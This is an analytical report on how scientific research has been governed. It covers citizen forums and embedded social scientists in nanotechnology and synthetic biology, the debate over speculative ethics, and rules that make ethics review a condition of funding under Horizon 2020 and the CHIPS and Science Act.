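In March 2008 the centre held the National Citizens' Technology Forum, on the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities. It was modelled on the Danish consensus conference, in which ordinary people study a subject, question experts and write recommendations together. The forum had 74 participants at six sites from New Hampshire to California (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, 2008).

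Each site recruited participants through newspaper and internet advertisements. Participants received a 61-page background document that included some of the NanoFutures scenes, and those who finished received $500. They met in person for a weekend, joined people from the other sites for nine two-hour online sessions, and met again for a final weekend. Each site then wrote its own report by consensus.

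All six reports expressed concern about whether regulation would work. Some sites wanted a new agency, while others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All six also asked for more public information. Five said research funding should put treating disease ahead of enhancement, and five wanted fair access to the results. Only three mentioned environmental damage.

The organisers gave participants a questionnaire before and after the forum. Hamlett and colleagues report these changes in views of the technologies:

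| Participants who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| had no opinion on whether risks or benefits were greater | 55% | 3% |
| thought the benefits were greater | 23% | 46% |
| thought the risks were greater | 6% | 28% |
| were worried | 65% | 80% |
| were hopeful | 98% | 98% |

Participants' average score on six factual questions also rose, from 4 to 5.3. Their support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. By the end, they opposed four of five imagined enhancements and supported only an implant to catch diseases before they became dangerous.

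The early opinions were weakly held. On a separate question about enhancing human abilities, 82 percent were at first at least somewhat certain that the benefits would exceed the risks, although more than half had no opinion when asked about the technologies in general. Some of the change in opinion may therefore reflect people forming a view for the first time, and the result of a quick poll on such a subject would depend heavily on the question asked.

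Cobb (2011), in *Creating informed public opinion*, is more cautious than the official report he co-wrote. The organisers chose 89 people from more than 350 applicants, but he could compare at most 73 of them before and after. Without random assignment, other influences during the month could explain part of the change. Republicans were also underrepresented, at 9 percent of the group against 27 percent of the country. Cobb finds that deliberation produced informed opinions and sometimes shifted preferences, but he does not think a consensus conference is obviously better than cheaper ways of informing people.

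Participants left feeling more competent to discuss these issues but less confident that their opinions could affect political outcomes. They had reason to doubt their influence. In Denmark a parliamentary technology board takes the citizens' recommendations to parliament, but the American forum had no formal or direct link to any policymaker's decision, as the book chapter *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out. Its organisers had nevertheless told recruits that they would be advising policymakers. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, records a presentation to policymakers, researchers and journalists in Washington late that year.

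The 2003 act offered a stronger link by requiring the council overseeing the nanotechnology programme to consider recommendations from the public discussions that the national coordinating office was supposed to arrange. But a university centre organised this forum, so it isn't clear that the council had any duty to consider what the citizens wrote.

### Social researchers in the laboratory

The centre pursued its third capacity, integration, by sending social scientists and humanists to work beside scientists. Erik Fisher had spent 33 months in a laboratory developing a way to do this, and wanted to know whether a shorter version would work elsewhere. His Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project began with a plan for ten doctoral students to study two laboratories each. It grew to 30 studies in 13 countries, covering nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other fields.

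A study ideally lasted 12 weeks. When a scientist had a decision to make, the scientist and the visiting researcher worked through a set of questions, called a decision protocol, about the goal, the problem, the alternatives and the people the work might affect. The researcher did not arrive with a list of ethical topics, and the scientists were free to ignore anything that came up.

In his final report to NSF, Fisher says that scientists came to see their work differently in 93 percent of the studies. In 83 percent they deliberated more about values, and in 66 percent they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research. The visitors were free to depart from the protocol, and eight of the 30 did not use it to structure their conversations. None of those eight recorded a change in research practice. About 90 percent of the other 22 did, including all 11 studies that used the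 protocol often.

The contrast is striking for such a modest intervention, but the visitors chose whether to use the protocol. Structured conversation is easier in a friendly laboratory, which is probably also more willing to change, so the difference may partly reflect the laboratories' goodwill. The people who documented the changes were also trying to encourage them. A better test would have assigned the protocol at random and had someone else judge the results.

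One group of scientists found a new approach to an experiment that had failed, and another cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. Fisher presents these changes as evidence that attention to society and scientific creativity can support each other. They help explain why scientists welcomed the visitors and why one suggested adding such collaboration to every PhD project. A faster process benefits the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the work became safer or fairer.

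Despite these reservations, STIR had the clearest measured effect of the centre's three exercises, and it took little time. It influenced individual experiments, which a scientist can change without anyone's permission. A 12-week visit was unlikely to change patent policy or the price of a finished product, because laboratories don't control them.

### The route to regulation

In 2024, NSF asked for advice on carrying out a law about ethics in its grants. In Guston and Daemmrich's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act*, Guston cites as evidence of the centre's influence the OECD's framework for anticipatory governance, guidance on responsible innovation from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, and a British Standards Institution guide for companies. He says that the council's guidance derives largely from anticipatory governance.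 All of these concern how to fund or conduct research, and the list includes no regulation of a nanotechnology product.

Rules on nanoparticle toxicity came instead from toxicology and agencies' existing powers. A federal working group coordinated research on how nanomaterials affect health and the environment. Responsibility for products was split among several agencies, including the EPA, the FDA, the Department of Agriculture and the Consumer Product Safety Commission.

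Progress was slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2012) found general agreement, nine years after the act, that regulators and investors still needed more information on health and safety. In January 2017 the EPA issued a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a general law on chemicals from 1976. The rule required companies to report the nanoscale materials they made or processed, with production volumes and what was known about exposure and health effects. Companies had to report only information they already had or could reasonably obtain, and did not have to run new tests.

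An agency setting an exposure limit needs to know how much harm a substance does at a given dose, and a scenario about brain chips can't provide that. Judging the Arizona centre by this standard is a little unfair, because it had given up its health and safety theme. But Guston also doubted the whole risk-based approach, arguing that risk, defined as a hazard multiplied by its probability, leaves out who gains and who loses and cannot handle a technology for which no data exist. Both points are reasonable, but they also meant that the centre was producing knowledge that regulators had no established way to use.

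The centre's influence through the people it hosted and trained is easier to see. Guston and Daemmrich report that it hosted more than 100 international scholars, and that its winter school, which outlived it, would have trained more than 170 early-career researchers by January 2025. These figures do not show what the trainees did later. The centre also paid a third of the tuition and stipend of some science and engineering doctoral students in return for their time. Some of these students wrote about social questions in their dissertations, and Guston credits them with opening new lines of research, including a way to estimate a product's environmental effects before it exists.

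There are few independent assessments of the centre. Radatz, Reinsborough and colleagues (2019) set out to assess its merits in *An assessment of engaged social science research in nanoscale science and engineering*, but Guston and Fisher were among the co-authors.

Funding for both centres ended in 2016, but the act, as amended to December 2022, still requires a research programme on societal concerns. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that the act authorised money for the agencies only through fiscal year 2008. In July 2024 the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office invited ten social scientists to a workshop to rebuild its links with their field. Few of them specialised in nanotechnology, which the office says was deliberate because it wanted to attract new people. One idea from the workshop was that calls for proposals might require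 or reward the inclusion of social scientists. Congress had told the programme to integrate such research more than twenty years earlier. Without a set-aside like the one for genomics, the programme had to recruit much of the expertise again, even though its legal duty had survived.

### Human Practices at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, linked laboratories at Berkeley, Stanford, Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities. Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer and bioengineer at Berkeley, directed it. NSF granted it about $23.3 million and required it to include research on ethics, security and social effects. In 2006, Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, and his colleague Gaymon Bennett took on that research, leading a team called Human Practices.

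Rabinow and Bennett thought the genome project had kept ethicists independent of the laboratory, studying the consequences of decisions that others had already made. Sharp (2012), in *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, a sympathetic review of their book about SynBERC, explains why they thought this model would fail for synthetic biology. Commercial incentives were already shaping which projects scientists chose and who would profit. Nobody could list the risks of such a new field in advance, so a catalogue of dangerous experiments would not be enough. Rabinow and Bennett instead wanted to help decide how the research was organised, and to ask whether it contributed to human flourishing.

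Rabinow had taken on a much larger job than the biologists thought they had given him. According to Jennifer Gollan's New York Times report, which GMWatch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), companies working with SynBERC wanted practical advice on what to tell the public after an accident. Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director, wanted a handbook that scientists and companies could understand. NSF wanted something closer to the companies' request than to Rabinow's philosophy. In March 2010, NSF reported that parts of the security research "appear to be primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and that progress would need a change in leadership.

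Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as leader of the social research. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left their research posts.

Rabinow said that he had given practical advice, outlining ways to improve security and preparedness in memorandums, papers and conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored it. He accused its scientists of indifference to the society that paid for their work, and feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble them into a dangerous virus. He said the communication plan wasn't his job. His book with Bennett describes biologists who were dismissive of their concerns, uninterested and sometimes hostile.

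Keasling said that Rabinow had failed both to explain what he wanted to do and to do it. He called the idea of a terrorist ordering and customising genetic sequences from a company "kind of far-fetched". SynBERC maintained that its DNA and proteins were no more dangerous than those biologists had used since the 1970s. Costa thought the biologists had been waiting for Rabinow to lead, while Rabinow had been waiting for them to show more enthusiasm.

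Costa's version fits the other evidence best, because it explains how both men could complain of inaction. NSF's criticism supports Keasling's complaint about the lack of usable results, but NSF had set up the arrangement, and it declined to discuss the dispute or its reasons for recommending new leadership. Whether Rabinow was right about the virus is a separate question, since he could have been right about the danger and still failed to produce guidance that the laboratory could follow.

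### Separate centres or embedded teams

Guston saw some of this as an external reviewer of SynBERC. He concludes in his 2024 response to NSF that "grafting even highly esteemed social science" onto an existing research effort does not work. He wants the collaboration to begin as early as possible, while the scientists are still deciding what to study. In another passage, apparently about the same centre, he describes a social science component that NSF had required as a condition of the award and that the applicants had not envisioned. The two sides lacked a shared vocabulary, then lacked respect for each other, and ended up alienated. He adds that social researchers in such projects are often too few, and too dependent on the technical work, to influence its direction.

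That diagnosis is persuasive about the early years but does not explain the later ones. *Designing Institutions and Processes to Enable Integrative Programs on the Societal Aspects* (2019), by the SynBERC investigators Kenneth Oye, Megan Palmer and Sam Weiss Evans, describes a more productive period. The share of NSF's money for social science and humanities grew from about 10 to about 25 percent. Researchers worked on how to screen orders for synthetic DNA, a subject close to the danger Rabinow had raised, and on human gene editing and the production of opiates by engineered organisms. They also helped with risk management at iGEM, an international student competition in genetic engineering. Some of the working relationships outlasted the centre.

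So social scientists can work successfully inside a research centre, at least according to people who took part. The later team seems to have done better partly because it addressed problems that biologists and companies recognised. It was also supported by an industrial advisory group that understood the need for work on risk and gave the social scientists credibility inside the centre. But a team that depends on industry for its standing will find it harder to ask Rabinow's questions about who profits from the research. Oye and colleagues say the social scientists had to find outside funding even with a quarter of the NSF money.

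They call SynBERC "integrated but unequal" and the nanotechnology centres "separate but equal". In their account, scholars at the nanotechnology centres had secure budgets and chose their own subjects, but worked far from the scientists and learned about new developments too late to influence them. The claim that these scholars had no influence is too strong for Arizona, where the diagnostics workshop and the STIR studies did reach scientists. It is fairer for the national programme as a whole, because a handful of workshops and 12-week visits could reach only a small part of it.

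Oye and colleagues propose combining the two designs by putting social scientists inside large research projects but giving them the money and independence that the Arizona centre had. They want a social scientist or humanist among the lead applicants from the first outline proposal, some funding from outside NSF's biology directorate, and mixed teams to review the work. They also expect disagreements over what counts as relevant research, and advise NSF to allow for them.

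Guston would keep separate centres as well. Both sides cite a synthetic biology workshop that NSF funded in 2014 and Guston led. Oye and colleagues write that its report favoured embedding social scientists in research projects, where they would help to frame the questions. Guston remembers a strong message that the field needed large stand-alone centres, embedded teams and grants for individual scholars. Each account favours the kind of institution its author had worked in, although the two approaches are compatible if there is enough money for both. NSF originally planned a single $13 million centre for nanotechnology. Guston now recommends one or two centres for every major technology on the government's list.

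## The dispute over speculative ethics in nanotechnology

The Arizona centre's scenes of brain chips were part of a large body of writing from the 2000s on what nanotechnology might do to human beings. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thought ethicists should write much less of it. He objected to what he called speculative ethics, in which ethicists treat a possible technology as if it were on its way. His critics answered that a society that waits for certainty will prepare too late. The dispute took place largely in *NanoEthics*, a journal that began in 2007, and it matters to any funder deciding how far ahead ethics researchers should look.

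### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) examined a type of sentence he found throughout the debate. It begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now, and along the way the reader stops asking whether the technology will ever exist.

He gave several examples. If someone could connect brains directly to machines, the machines might read people's minds, so the research threatens privacy. If molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom) becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, governments need to prepare for an age of global abundance and reorganise their economies. If machines come to act more independently, legislators need to change the criminal law so that courts can hold machines responsible.

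Nordmann's clearest example is ageing. He accepts that if people could ever stop the ageing process, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version of this argument, anyone who doubts that the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. A question about an imagined situation has become a duty to support a research programme today, however unlikely it is to work. Nordmann quotes nobody who makes the shortened argument outright. The closest is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research on ageing, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

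One way writers can lose the "if" is by extending a trend. In 2002, paralysed patients with electrodes in their brains could spell out words on a screen at 2 bits a minute. Four years later they could manage 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, such patients might communicate at close to the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann objected that progress in spelling by concentration was not a trend towards reading thoughts, because scientists had not established that a thought is an object in one person's brain.

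Another way is to make the new technology look like the old. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature, which would make enhancing people's bodies more of the same. Nordmann replied that plumbing adapts the world to people's limited powers without extending them.

A third is to shift the burden of proof. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He concluded that it was important to consider that intelligent machines might exist within 50 years. Nordmann compared this to creationists demanding equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. Nordmann's logic is sound, since not knowing that something is impossible says little about how likely it is.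 But AI has turned out to be a poor example, because AI systems now do much of the work that needed a trained expert in 2007. Bostrom was right to take the possibility seriously, even if his argument for doing so was weak.

Nordmann accepted some ethical work about the future. He contrasted nanotechnology with global warming, where politicians and the public had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. He remarked that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water. He also accepted philosophers' use of fantastic cases to explore what people value, as long as nobody mistakes the cases for forecasts. And he exempted from his criticism technologies that already temporarily alter people's bodies or abilities, such as glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra.

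### Scarce concern and unintelligible questions

The second of Nordmann's three charges, after faulty reasoning, was waste. He wrote that "ethical concern is a scarce resource" and that spending time on incredible futures takes it from developments already under way. His main example was deep-brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes relieve tremors or severe depression when switched on. The treatment can restore a nearly normal life, but it also affects mood and could let someone else adjust a person by remote control. He thought ethicists fascinated by mind-reading machines were paying too little attention to it. He said the same of radio tags that let buildings track people and objects, and of new materials, which he expected to matter as much as plastics had in the twentieth century.

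Nordmann's third, more philosophical charge was that there is no adequate standard for judging whether enhanced human beings would be better off. A fixed human nature is historically implausible, and present-day values seem irrelevant to a world assumed to have left them behind. Deciding for future people what is good for them is paternalistic, but leaving the decision to them means giving up on ethics. He added that people can imagine being stronger or faster, one trait at a time, but cannot say what a better humanity would be. It isn't clear, for instance, that the world would improve if many more people were like Gandhi. Debates about enhancement therefore, he argued, end up treating a person as a machine with adjustable settings.

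This is the weakest of the three, because it would rule out too much. Legislators set policy on pensions and the climate for people whose values they cannot know, and parents choose an education that will change what their children want. Nordmann allows people to judge an imagined future by their own values, provided they remember that its inhabitants may not share them, and most of the ethicists he criticises need no more than that.

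He proposed instead that ethicists ask why anyone should accept a particular promise now, an approach he called vision assessment. They would examine how credible the promise is, whether the technology solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what the promise implies is wrong with the present. He suggested that they focus on extrapolations used to justify currently funded research. This test is easy to apply, but it gives funders great influence over which futures ethicists examine, and it would miss dangers from research that no one currently funds.

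### A surplus of speculation

Two years later, Nordmann and Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, made the charge of waste more specific. In 2003, three researchers at the University of Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology, and that only closing the gap immediately would avoid a moratorium on the use of nanomaterials. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) listed what had appeared since, including a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports. They concluded that ethicists had met a new demand for nanoethics with an "over-supply of speculative ethics", and that a different gap had opened between the ethics and the work in laboratories.

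They argued that ethicists who worried about the privacy of thoughts had skipped the hard scientific questions. The brain adapts to an implant, and other regions may take over the functions the implant is meant to serve, so nobody could predict how well it would work. Mind reading would also need progress in linguistics or psychology, and rapid progress in sensors does not make those fields advance equally fast. Meanwhile, few ethicists had written about remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

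Nordmann and Rip did not count how many of the 100 publications were speculative, so their claim of a surplus of speculative work rests on their impression as well-informed readers. They also did not show that the people who wrote about mind reading would otherwise have studied patient monitoring. Some of the demand for speculation came from Congress, which had asked for work on enhanced intelligence and superhuman AI in its 2003 act.

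### When an unlikely disaster deserves preparation

In one nanoethics collection, the editors had defended speculation by arguing that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip replied that this argument leaves out the other questions ethicists could have studied with the same time and money.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache gave a fuller defence in 2008, which King, Whitaker and Jones reconstruct in *Speculative Ethics* before testing it. On their reading, she argues that some unlikely developments would do great harm or great good, and that people can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the good ones only if ethicists have first worked out which are which. If ethicists wait until a technology is imminent, science proceeds without moral guidance. Roache thought the argument over speculation was a distraction, and that ethicists should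 concentrate on what is most valuable, whether it lies in the present or the future.

A calculation with invented figures shows where she is right. Suppose a funder with $1 million must choose between two proposals. The first would study a nanoparticle already on sale that has a 30 percent chance of causing $20 million of harm. The study would halve that chance, for an expected benefit of $3 million (15 percent of $20 million). The second would halve the probability of a catastrophe that would cause $10 billion of harm. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected benefit is $5 million (half of one-thousandth of $10 billion). Preparing for the unlikely catastrophe is then the better use of the money, and a rule that ethicists should study only likely problems would lead the funder to the wrong choice.

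The comparison depends on knowing the probability, however:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected benefit of preparing | Better use of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $50 million | Prepare for the catastrophe |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | Prepare for the catastrophe |
| 1 in 10,000 | $500,000 | Study the nanoparticle |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5,000 | Study the nanoparticle |

Preparing is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 1 in 1,700. In 2007, nobody could have said with any confidence whether the risk from molecular manufacturing was above or below that. Averaging the estimates does not solve the problem. If the funder gives all four rows equal weight, the expected benefit of preparing is nearly $14 million, but 90 percent of that comes from the first row, which assumes a probability of 1 in 100. The decision then depends on whether that estimate was reasonable, which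 the funder could not judge to begin with.

A funder in this position could first pay for research that narrows the range, such as having chemists and physicists assess whether the technology is feasible. Or it could prepare measures that take effect only when a stated warning sign appears, which is the idea behind the "if-then commitments" of some AI companies. Both options continue to treat the technology as an "if", which Nordmann accused ethicists of failing to do.

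King and colleagues also object to Roache's example of a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the plaintiffs feared might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. They answer that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. If any chance of an immense catastrophe were enough to stop an activity, chemists could make no new compounds, since one of them might set off a reaction that destroys the ozone layer.

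Roache's better example is a child trapped in a cave. Rescuers will search even when they are unlikely to find the child alive, and most people would be horrified if they refused. King and colleagues change the story so that several children are lost in different caves and there are too few rescuers to search them all. The rescuers should then begin where they have the best chance of success. This version is closer to a funder's situation, but it assumes that the same loss is at stake in every cave. If one cave held a hundred children, the rescuers might be right to search it first despite a smaller chance of success, which was Roache's original point.

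She also argued that a rule of studying only present problems would have ruled out studying bacteria that resist every antibiotic, because some drug still worked against each infection. King and colleagues reply that resistant infections were already killing people, so work on the present problem would also prepare for the later one. They take a position between Nordmann's and Roache's, holding that ethicists have legitimate reason to consider unlikely futures but must weigh each against present problems by its likelihood and the harm or benefit at stake.

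Expected value also leaves out that speculation may help people notice questions. Diane Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), which draws mainly on information technology, defends speculative thinking because it can bring neglected values to light, suggest new ways to frame an issue and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. That is a good reason to do some speculative thinking, but it doesn't help in deciding how much to do.

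### Attempts to repair the method

Other scholars accepted that careless speculation was a problem and tried to make speculation more disciplined. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) divides ethical questions into three levels. At the technology level, ethicists ask what follows from a technology's basic features. Early observers of nuclear power, for example, could tell that it would produce radioactive waste however engineers developed it. At the artifact level, ethicists study the kinds of device that engineers are likely to build, such as a phone that records its owner's location. The application level concerns particular uses by particular people. A computer game might be harmless for most players but deepen the isolation of someone with few friends.

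Each level needs its own evidence. Engineers can describe a technology's basic features, but ethicists need forecasts for its devices and uses. Brey would start with existing forecasts and then consult panels that include historians, sociologists and marketing experts as well as engineers. He would even take ideas from science fiction, if someone then checks whether they are feasible. He admits that no secure method exists and that some of the devices ethicists predict will never appear.

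The scheme helps show which conclusions would hold even if a forecast failed. The possible toxicity of very small particles follows from what nanotechnology is, so it belongs at or near the first level. Concerns about the privacy of thoughts depend on a device that may not work and on someone's decision to use it for surveillance. Brey still prefers forecasting to an ethics based only on a technology's basic features because forecasting identifies more issues, whereas Nordmann complained that ethicists had already raised too many.

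Brey also discusses a method that is relevant to Nordmann's third charge. Marianne Boenink and her colleagues write scenarios in which moral views change along with the technology, to avoid judging the society of 2030 by the standards of 2010. Privacy, for instance, may matter less to people who have grown up with personal data everywhere. Brey objects that the method predicts which controversies people will have and how they will settle them, whereas the task of ethics is to work out how they ought to settle them.

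Armin Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, conceded more to the critics. In 2010 he argued that speculation has a place, provided that its authors first make clear what anyone knows about the future in question. He did not consider the result applied ethics and proposed calling it explorative philosophy, whose purpose is to understand what visions of the future reveal about the people who hold them now. In an opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School, the author similarly holds that imaginary, idealised technologies can yield only theoretical knowledge, so the more an ethicist has to guess about a technology's features, the less the ethicist should recommend in practice. Seth Lazar has since defended work on AI's future within limits of this kind. Speculative work may therefore deserve a grant as philosophy even when it would not deserve one as advice to a regulator.

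Nordmann later extended his criticism to anticipatory governance, the approach that had guided the Arizona centre, and concluded that it did not need anticipation. Urueña (2022) replies in *Responsibility through Anticipation?* that Nordmann was thinking only of prediction. Urueña tests four kinds of anticipation against three dangers Nordmann had identified: people may come to treat one future as settled, lose sight of the present, or imagine that they control what comes next.

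Prediction, which means working out what a technology will probably do, is exposed to all three dangers, and the designers of anticipatory governance had already rejected it. Strategic planning starts from a future that someone wants to reach or avoid and works backwards. It can easily create an illusion of control, though less so if planners treat the target as a rough guide. In exploration, researchers compare several futures, which makes it harder to regard any of them as settled, but they still take some assumptions for granted and can lose sight of the present. The last kind, which Urueña calls critical-hermeneutic, involves studying the visions already in circulation by asking who promotes them, what assumptions they rest on and who would gain from them. According to Urueña, this kind avoids all three dangers. It is much the same as the vision assessment that Nordmann had recommended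 in 2007, so their disagreement is more about terminology than about what ethicists should do.

Urueña's test is theoretical, and he says that only close study of real exercises can show whether they avoid the dangers. For example, the Arizona centre meant its scenes to open up discussion, but some of the citizens who read them in 2008 may have taken them as forecasts. His classification also doesn't answer the charge of waste, because scholars who spend a year interpreting visions of immortality still have less time to work on patient monitoring.

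### How ethicists can strengthen a promise

Speculative ethics may also help promote the technology it examines. Nordmann and Rip observed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical study of its predicted uses, because an ethicist who worries about a device lends credibility to the claim that it will work. This may be partly due to what Rip called a division of moral labour. Nordmann (2010) explains in *Philosophy of Technoscience in the Regime of Vigilance* that people on one side of such a division often know little about the other side's methods. Ethicists who have to take technical promises on trust are likely to repeat them.

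The best-known evidence comes from outside nanotechnology. Sociologists had often studied how hopes and fears shape genetic technologies, but had seldom asked what part bioethicists played. In *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, Hedgecoe (2010) reviewed publications on pharmacogenetics, the use of genetic tests to choose a patient's drugs, and concluded that bioethicists had helped to reinforce expectations for the field. This can happen because anyone writing about who should have access to a personalised drug has to assume that the drug works. A review of publications can establish that ethicists repeated a promise, but not that any investor or health minister believed it as a result.

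Scientists can also use ethics in this way. King and colleagues describe a 1999 lecture in which Francis Collins of the genome project imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 who takes a set of genetic tests and receives preventive drugs based on the results. The obstacles Collins warned of were ethical and practical, such as the misuse of genetic information and inadequately trained doctors. The main obstacle was the science, and by 2010 genetic medicine of this kind still had little effect on most patients' care. But a listener could easily have concluded from the lecture that the science was nearly finished and that only the ethics and training remained to be worked out.

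King and colleagues think early ethics work on genetics was beneficial because it allowed people to prepare guidelines and legislation, even though the forecast timetable was wrong. Much of that work concerned how insurers and employers might use a test result, and their incentives did not depend on whether the new drugs arrived on time.

Ethicists can exaggerate harms as well as benefits. In 2016 Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, asked whether scholars of the ethics of genetics had themselves engaged in hype, and "ethics hype" has become a name for the problem. Proving it requires comparing the harms that ethicists predicted with the harms that occurred. Hall and Rich provided some of the little evidence of this kind when they found that US health insurers almost never used predictive genetic tests against healthy people. Ethicists also have reasons to exaggerate. Johnson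 and Romanis (2023) describe growing pressure on bioethics researchers to demonstrate impact, and impact is easier to claim when the technology they study is about to transform society.

### What became of the imagined technologies

Molecular manufacturing has not arrived. The engineer Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986), along with the fear that tiny self-copying machines might turn the world into "grey goo". By 2004 Drexler was complaining that this fear was interfering with research. He had also concluded that molecular manufacturing did not need self-copying machines, so banning them could remove the danger.

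According to Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, the physicist Richard Jones's account of a talk by Nordmann, Nordmann wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing was possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council examined the question and found that nobody could yet reliably predict how well such systems would eventually perform. Defenders of the idea point out that living cells already assemble proteins molecule by molecule. That supports the claim that some manufacturing of this kind is physically possible, but Nordmann complained that people kept confusing what the laws of nature allow with what engineers can build. The 20-to-50-year forecast he quoted runs from 2027 to 2057, so it has not strictly failed. Nanotechnology's main products so far have been much plainer, such as tiny particles and carbon nanotubes for circuits, textiles and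 cosmetics.

Brain implants have made more progress than Nordmann expected. In 2023 a team led from Stanford University reported that an implant had turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop that predicted something close to natural speech by 2020 was too optimistic, but closer to the truth than Nordmann's readers would have guessed. He was right that this is different from reading thoughts, since the implant decodes signals for moving the mouth. Even so, the ethicists who wrote early about brain devices, now the subject of an OECD recommendation, seem to have chosen their topic more sensibly than those who planned for universal abundance.

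The Arizona centre gave up its health and safety theme but still wrote its scenarios, which is the best evidence that speculative work displaced work on the risks ethicists passed over. However, few ethicists could have run a toxicity test, and nothing in the dispute links the slow regulation of nanoparticles to their choice of subject.

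## Ethics review as a condition of research money

While Nordmann and his critics disagreed about what ethicists should study, some funders have made scientists themselves consider a project's social effects before they receive money for it. Such a rule can cover far more research than a centre like Arizona's, but it gives researchers a reason to write whatever will get them approved. The European Union tried it across a whole research programme, the US Congress ordered NSF to adopt it, and the AI conference NeurIPS applied a version to papers. The best evidence that it can change projects comes from a much smaller scheme at Stanford University, which holds back grants until a panel has finished its review.

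### Responsible research in Horizon 2020

Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, had a budget of nearly €80 billion. It made responsible research and innovation (RRI), the successor to ELSA, a "cross-cutting issue" that researchers in every field should address. The European Commission divided RRI into public engagement, gender equality, science education, ethics, governance and open access to results. A separate programme, Science with and for Society, had about €462 million for work on these subjects.

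No one was responsible for enforcing RRI as a whole. Evaluators scored most proposals on scientific excellence, impact and the quality of the plan, so a team could win a grant while saying little about the public. The Commission did enforce a narrower ethics review of issues such as human subjects, animals and personal data, and could hold up a grant until the applicants met its conditions. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) list Horizon 2020 among several funders that ask applicants about impact. They argue that applicants have little incentive to mention harm because these funders' criteria mostly refer to public benefit.

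In a 2020 assessment in the journal *Science*, Peter Novitzky and colleagues found that the programme had not consistently integrated ethics, public engagement or open access. The next programme, Horizon Europe, began in 2021 without a separate successor to Science with and for Society. It kept responsible research as a general aim and tightened some parts of it. Universities and public bodies now need a gender equality plan to be eligible for money, and grantees must make their articles free to read as soon as they are published. Both policies had strong supporters of their own, which may be why they lasted. They are also the parts of RRI that an official can check in a few minutes, whereas judging whether a team has thought well about its effect on society takes an expert.

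### An unfinished rule at the National Science Foundation

NSF has judged proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts" since 1997. The philosopher Adam Briggle called the second criterion a "sleight of hand" because it counted every impact as good and so held nobody to account. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 could have corrected this.

The section, which PolicyRisk's *Research Ethics* reproduces in full, gave the NSF director 24 months to revise the instructions for applicants. Proposals would have to include ethical and societal considerations where applicable. Applicants could describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable" risks to society, or state that none was apparent. They could also explain how they would reduce the risks and which partners might help. Congress told NSF to define foreseeable risk with outside advice, pay for research on preventing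 harm, and encourage grantees to update their assessments every year.

In *Making the Most of the "Ethical and Societal Considerations" in the CHIPS and Science Act* (2023), Guston, who had directed the Arizona centre, welcomed the section. He wrote that Congress had never before asked NSF to do this for everything it funds, and stressed that the considerations "shall factor into award decisions". But the same sentence of the law continues "as deemed necessary by the Director". A director who thought it rarely necessary could comply by adding a box to the application form where applicants say they foresee no harm.

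The weak wording was partly deliberate. Representative Haley Stevens, then the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for research, explained in *CHIPS and Science Opens a Door for Society* that the provisions were meant to fit an American tradition of scientific self-governance. Congress would trust researchers to solve the ethical problems in their work, with help from ethicists if needed.

NSF had until 9 August 2024 to settle how to include ethical considerations in its instructions for applicants. Eighteen days after that deadline, it published a *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), in which it asked, among other things, how to include them. It later extended the time for replies to 13 December.

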